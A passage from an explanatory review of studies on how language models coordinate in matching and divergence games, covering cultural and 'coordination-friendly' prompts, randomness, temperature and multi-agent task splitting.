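Personas made matching worse because they differed from run to run, whereas the culture prompt gives every run the same city and says the partner is from there too. It changes the player's identity, the partner's identity and the basis for choosing at once, so the scores can't show which change mattered most. The partner's identity is the least likely candidate, since describing the partner as a person had almost no effect in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment.

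The culture prompt did not help on the question with Florida and Ontario. Aharon and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to identify the cultural reason for people's choice. The wording may also have contributed, since a state is not an activity or an object someone would want to obtain, and being from Nottingham doesn't obviously favour one American state over another.

The distinctness prompt moved the models to Ontario, whereas people had chosen the more famous Florida. With this prompt, the models scored 4.96 on this question when picking freely and 4.75 when guessing, but only 2.86 when trying to match. One possible reason is that the prompt doesn't mention whether the partner received the same recommendation. A model that ignores its partner can follow the advice, while a model that thinks about its partner may doubt that the partner will follow it.

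GPT-oss-120B's choice of 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English league, shows how the culture prompt can mislead a model that reasons at length. The prompt led the model to look for a year that is special to Nottingham, when it needed to predict which year ordinary people there would write down. A football fan could also defend 1979 or 1980, when the club won the European Cup.

### Better matches among models, but not with people

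A prompt that helps models match each other may not help a model match a person. On the prize question, the distinctness prompt made the models match each other more often by moving them to "win nothing", while nearly all the people chose money. Even if every run that didn't choose "win nothing" had chosen money, a person and a model would have matched only about one time in four.

Aharon and colleagues also mixed people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's under each prompt. The mixed-pair estimates below assume that the model's own NCI was 2 throughout. If it was 2.5, the estimates would be 0.25 lower.

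| Coordinate task | Plain | Distinctness | Ranked cues | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, combined group (people alone: 1.85) | 1.31 | 1.86 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Amsterdam, mixed pairs, estimated | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Nottingham, combined group (people alone: 2.18) | 1.31 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 1.69 |
| Nottingham, mixed pairs, estimated | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

In Amsterdam, all three instructions raised the combined group's match rate to roughly that of people alone. The distinctness prompt worked best, probably because people there already tended to choose the odd one out when coordinating.

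In Nottingham, models matched people even less often with the distinctness prompt than with the plain prompt. The culture prompt worked best of the three, but it only raised the match rate of human-model pairs from below chance to about chance or slightly above. With the culture prompt, Llama and Qwen matched themselves more often than people matched each other. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that gains from this prompt show a fit with one population's sense of what stands out, not with a universal human one.

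### Coordination-friendly definitions

The culture prompt is useful only if a player knows where its partner is from. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* proposes an instruction for players who know almost nothing about their partners. This instruction, called a coordination-friendly definition, is a short text of general principles that independent developers would agree to share, in the simplest case by adding it to their agents' prompts. The idea comes from earlier research on zero-shot coordination, which looks for a training rule that all designers could adopt before they know which games their agents will play.

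Hayler and colleagues wrote one definition by hand. Under this version, a move is not coordination-friendly if it depends on an arbitrary convention. There are two checks:

1. Could a different but equivalent signalling code replace this one?
2. Could two players in the same position swap roles?

The model should avoid a move if the answer to either question is yes, after considering whether the convention is arbitrary or essential to the game.

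In Cat and Dog, signalling with the light fails the first check, while removing the wall, which guarantees 5 points, passes. The four models that had played each other in every combination averaged 3.3 points without the definition and exactly 5 with it, whoever the partner was. Hayler and colleagues also tried replacing the definition with examples of good play from three other games. With the examples, the average was 4.3 and some pairs still lost points, perhaps because a model has to work out the principle from the examples before applying it.

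The definition also removed the harm that extra reasoning had done to smaller models. At high effort, it raised GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog from 0.86 to 4.92 and Grok 4.1 Fast's from 0.41 to 5.00.

Hayler and colleagues found a second definition by automated search. GPT-5.4 repeatedly proposed changes to a set of candidate definitions. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs separately, and a critic model revised them to comply with each candidate. The search kept the candidates that made the programs work better together. It used only two games, Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn.

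The resulting definition is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It advises players to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner infers one particular unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this definition than with the hand-written one when it played directly, without writing a program. Programs written by different models improved modestly with the new definition, but programs written separately by the same model did not. Neither definition helped models playing directly in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own.

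### The cost of playing safe

The table shows average scores before and after adding the hand-written definition. The first two columns are for copies of one model playing directly, and the last is for programs written by different models.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 → 5.00 | 4.50 → 5.00 | −0.51 → 4.46 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 95.80 → 50.00 | 82.71 → 50.00 | 25.49 → 36.23 |
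| Card game with two equally good codes | 7.80 → 7.78 | 7.88 → 7.20 | 9.53 → 7.10 |
| A number from 0 to 10 | 0.62 → 0.97 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.73 |

The drawback is clearest in the ten-round signalling game. With the definition, copies of both models took the safe option of revealing the correct lever in every round, which earned 50 points. Signalling and risking one guess would have averaged 90 points and never earned less than 80. The first guess is right half the time, so it earns nothing on average. Right or wrong, it shows both players which lever goes with that signal, so they can earn 10 points in each of the other nine rounds.

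The definition discourages the first signal because the code is arbitrary at that point. After one round, the code is no longer arbitrary because the players have a shared history. Models without the definition had mostly exploited that history.

Hayler and colleagues report that the definition reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. Those counts overstate the improvement, because they include two versions of the signalling game in which average scores fell by 35 to 48 per cent. In those versions, only a result of 49.5 points or below counted as a failure, so always playing safe counted as a success.

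In Brittle Bridge, one player has to go first, and the players are otherwise identical. With the definition, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast no longer lost heavily by collapsing the bridge, but they sometimes got stuck waiting for each other. The average score improved from about −150 to −16, but the failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent.

In the card game, programs by different models had already converged on the alphabetical code. The definition made some programs abandon the code, and their average fell below the 8 points that the safe option would have given.

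In the game with numbers from 0 to 10, which is the closest to pure coordination, the definition helped copies that played directly but made programs by different models match less often. The whole drop came from pairs involving DeepSeek V3.2, whose programs' match rate with the others fell from 83 per cent to 33 per cent. The definition seems unlikely to help much in such a game, because every choice depends on an arbitrary convention and no option is safe, so a strict reading rules out every move.

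The definition helped programs choose between a lever that paid slightly more and one with a big red arrow. They consistently chose the higher payoff, even though the definition contains nothing about payoffs. One explanation is that following the arrow looks arbitrary, because it could just as easily have marked another lever.

Hayler and colleagues accept that their definitions can make agents coordinate too little, but prefer this to agents relying on conventions that their partners don't share. That preference is reasonable when a single mistake has severe consequences, but much less convincing when players can recover from a mistake, as in the signalling game.

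### Whether a shared instruction counts as communication

Players in a pure coordination game can't communicate beforehand. If their developers agree on a text and give it to both players, the developers have arguably communicated on their behalf. For example, the developers could have agreed that a lit bulb means a cat, which would have made the game trivial.

Zero-shot coordination research lets developers agree on general principles but not on strategies for a particular game. A coordination-friendly definition counts as a general principle because it doesn't mention cats or lights, and whoever writes it needn't know which games the agents will face.

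This reply only partly succeeds. The instruction "Choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet" doesn't mention any particular game either, and two players who both followed it would match on every list they read in the same language. But it is plainly a code that the players share in advance, so a high score would show that models can follow instructions, not that they can find a focal point.

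A more useful test is whether an instruction would help a player whose partner had never seen it. The alphabetical rule wouldn't, unless the partner used the same rule. The culture prompt could help if the partner was from Nottingham and the model knew what people there would choose. The advice to remove the wall in Cat and Dog helps with almost any partner, who then sees the animal and only has to name it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already played this way successfully when neither it nor its partners had the definition.

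## When the reward is for different answers

A shared rule such as "pick the option that comes first alphabetically" helps two players only when they want to match. In a divergence game, both players earn the reward only if their answers differ. The game tests whether models control how similar their answers are. A model that responds to the goal should spread its answers out, whereas one that matches its copy out of habit will keep matching and lose the reward.

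### Why differing should be easy

A player who chooses at random among n options matches a partner with probability 1/n, and so succeeds in a divergence game with probability (n − 1)/n. That is 50 per cent for heads or tails, 90 per cent for ten options and 99 per cent for the numbers from 1 to 100. Ballestero and colleagues prove that no strategy guarantees a higher probability of success.

Labels help players match, but they are much less useful when players must give different answers. Two players could win every time if one took heads and the other took tails, but they would need to know which player was which. A rule based only on the options gives both players the same answer.

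Two copies of one model have an extreme form of this problem. Given the same prompt at the lowest temperature, they fail every time because they choose the same answer, even if they reason carefully first.

Randomness helps up to a limit. If both players draw from the same distribution, in which option k has probability pₖ, they differ with probability:

1 − Σ pₖ²

This probability is largest when all the options are equally likely, when it equals 1 − 1/n. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Scene*, a study of teams of identical agents, that the limit holds for every model, prompt and temperature, as long as the agents share one distribution. Two indistinguishable players therefore can't exceed the success rate that random choice guarantees.

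### Models avoid the obvious answer and still collide

In their divergence treatment, Ballestero and colleagues asked 97 people and the same 16 models the same 12 open questions. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4 per cent of the time, pairs of copies of one model 27 per cent and pairs of different models 9 per cent. Players who chose at random, with equal probability, from the 26 letters, the 12 months and 100 answers to each of the other ten questions would agree about 2 per cent of the time. People came close to that without any random device.

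The models did respond to the reward, since copies had agreed 58 per cent of the time when picking freely. Self-agreement fell in 15 of the 16 models, all except Gemma 3 27B, but by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with itself 85 per cent of the time when rewarded for matching and 12 per cent when rewarded for differing, so it had considerable control over how similar its answers were. When rewarded for differing, the 11 reasoning models agreed with themselves 24 per cent of the time on average (17 per cent without Gemma) and the other five 34 per cent, although the two groups had been about equally good at matching.

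The answers suggest why copies collide. The table shows the most common one on five questions, pooled over all 16 models.

| Question | Models, when differing pays | People, when differing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | q (32.7%) | a (7.3%) |
| Month | September (29.8%) | February (16.7%) |
| Colour | Teal (26.5%) | Purple (11.5%) |
| Shape | Pentagon (19.9%) | Triangle (15.8%) |
| City | Kyoto (16.6%) | Oslo (3.3%) |

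Almost a third of the letters the models chose were "q", which is rare in English text and so an obvious choice for anyone avoiding common letters. When two copies of a model both follow the rule "choose something unusual", they choose the same unusual thing. People still gave some ordinary answers, such as "a" and the triangle, but spread their other choices more widely.

The models seem to have understood the task. They wrote about 621,000 sentences of reasoning in this treatment, compared with 349,000 when the reward was for matching. According to the model that classified these texts, the most common plans were to pick something obscure or to avoid the obscure answers that others would pick. The second plan takes an extra step of reasoning, but a copy of the same model can take that step too. The share of texts in these strategic categories was 68 percentage points higher than in free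 picking, but agreement was only 31 points lower.

Telling a model that its partner used an identical copy of the same model lowered agreement by 2 points on average, which is within the margin of error. The models without reasoning training gained significantly from the information, though they had started out worse. Giving each run the profile of a different human participant didn't reduce agreement across all pairs of models.

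### Long lists, random draws and temperature

The models could think of many answers, so a shortage of them can't explain the collisions. Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of the models to list 100 valid answers to each question, or every valid answer for letters and months, and most of the lists had over 90 valid entries.

They then showed each model its own list and told it to choose one entry uniformly at random. Copies agreed 12 per cent of the time and different models 4 per cent. The same 14 models had averaged 26 per cent in the divergence treatment, so a plain instruction to draw from a list worked better than the models' own strategies. But 12 per cent is still about six times what an even draw would give, so the models weren't choosing uniformly at random.

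Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, isolated this weakness with a task without a partner. Six models had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as one in three and two in three. When they reasoned first, they chose the more likely letter almost every time. Even when the two letters should have been equally likely, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84 per cent of the time.

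Foster then let the models request a random number between 0 and 1. The average gap between the stated and actual frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what sampling error alone would produce. The models requested a number in nearly every one of these decisions, but in a game of opposed interests several of them often did not. A developer who needs random answers would do better to require the draw than to make it optional.

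Raising the temperature is a cruder way to add randomness. Ballestero and colleagues reran all three treatments on ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. The lowest setting raised agreement everywhere, which helped the models when they had to match and hurt them when they had to differ. The highest setting lowered agreement everywhere, but not by a statistically significant amount. At both settings, people were still better than the models at giving different answers.

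### Copies that know they face copies

Sinishaw and colleagues told their 13 models that every counterpart was running the same model, and tested them on seven kinds of two-player game, some of which, such as the prisoner's dilemma, involve conflicting interests. Players had two to ten actions, with rotated labels.

Their score is 0 at the Nash benchmark (the worst equilibrium with identical strategies), 1 at the best joint outcome and −1 at the worst. So in a two-option game that rewards only different answers, a score of 0 means the copies differ half the time, and −0.5 means they differ a quarter of the time.

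| Kind of game | Two hosted models | Eleven open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pays | GPT-5.6 Luna between 0.86 and 1.00 | The best came close to the hosted models |
| Differing pays | GPT-5.6 Luna between 0.86 and 1.00 | Hardest game of the seven, with several below −0.5 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the other hosted model, reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. Among the open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B did well when matching was rewarded and scored below −0.5 when differing was rewarded. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern on the open questions. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that knowing about a shared identity helps models match but can hurt them when they need to differ, since it may lead both copies to use the same rule of thumb.

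Randomness can't explain GPT-5.6 Luna's success. Two copies that draw from the same distribution differ at most 1 − 1/n of the time, which is a score of 0 if every mismatch earns the same reward. A score near 1 requires the copies to behave differently, so their prompts must have differed in some way. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the players had no index to break the tie, yet they also describe querying the copies "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompts contained those numbers, GPT-5.6 Luna could have used a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 the second". The weaker models would then have had the same rule available and failed to use it.

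### Matching in teams

Larger groups had trouble even with matching. Sinishaw and colleagues formed two teams of two or three agents, all running the same model, and gave both teams a higher reward when similar shares of each team chose each action. They tested only the open-weight models because running the hosted ones would have cost too much.

With two actions, Gemma 4 e4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B had the best score, 0.13, and eight of the other nine models scored below 0. With three actions, Gemma 4 e4B dropped to −0.12, and nearly every other model scored below the benchmark in nearly every kind of game. In two-player games, by contrast, the number of actions made little difference.

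Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that there are too many possibilities for the models to handle. A team of three can split over two actions in 4 ways and over three actions in 10, and an agent has to guess how both teams will split. This explanation is plausible but untested, and each team game had only eight or nine trials.

Some decline would occur even without confusion. If each agent independently chooses the group's favourite 90 per cent of the time, two agents both choose it 81 per cent of the time, but five agents all choose it only 59 per cent of the time. Yuan and colleagues increased a team from two to five agents that all had to choose the same target, and every method they compared with their own did worse as the team grew.

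### Setting up several agents

Running several agents on one model with one prompt and a low temperature makes them agree, which helps if they have to settle on the same file name or meeting place. It also makes them duplicate each other's work if they have to divide a task. Using different models or a higher temperature reduces this duplication, but the agents then match less often when they need to agree.

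Yuan and colleagues' experiments show how sharp the trade-off can be. Two copies of a Qwen model saw eight targets and had ten steps to take them all, without communicating. In the splitting version, an agent took a target only if the other agent chose a different one. In the meeting version, both had to choose the same target in the same step. Each agent had a label, Leader or Follower. The table shows how often the team took all eight targets in time.

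| How the agents reason | Splitting, same list order | Splitting, shuffled order | Meeting, same list order | Meeting, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 92% | 97% | 1% |
| Predict the partner, then respond | 73% | 92% | 87% | 0% |
| Follow a shared scheme for dividing work | 99% | 99% | 100% | 92% |

When the two copies saw the targets in different orders, each chose the first target on its own list, even though the prompt warned that the orders might differ. This worked when the copies had to choose different targets but failed when they had to choose the same one.

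Predicting the partner's choice helped less than one might expect. If both agents predict that the other will take the red ball, both take the blue one and still collide. The agents' predictions were right over 90 per cent of the time when they had to make the same choice, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they had to make different ones.

The shared scheme tells each agent to work out whether the targets call for meeting or splitting, put them in a standard order, and take the part that goes with its label. The scheme depends on the label. At the lowest temperature, agents with the same scheme and identical descriptions finished the splitting task in 0.7 per cent of episodes. Calling them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7 per cent, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100 per cent. Without labels, agents finished only 11.3 per cent of episodes even at a temperature of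 1. With labels but no scheme, no team finished at the lowest temperature.

Only one agent needs the scheme, at least when both see the targets in the same order. An agent with the scheme finished every splitting episode and 98 per cent of meeting episodes when paired with a partner that simply took the most useful action.

*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that shared random numbers don't help identical agents make different choices, because every agent sees the same number. Each agent needs to draw its own number, and two agents can still draw the same one.

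The same failure occurs in ordinary work. Anthropic describes parallel Claude agents that did well while there were many failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. When they began compiling the Linux kernel, which is one large task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

Asking agents to be different is a weak remedy. In *TIDE* (2026), a study of agents that search for problems in a body of material, every agent after the first was asked to look for less obvious problems that the others would probably miss. In one setting this helped the group find more, but the group found less than a single agent did. In another setting the results got worse. Assigning the differences beforehand seems to work better. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) found that parallel search agents tend to open with nearly identical queries. Choosing a varied set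 of opening queries before any agent started improved results by five to seven points on questions that require several linked searches.
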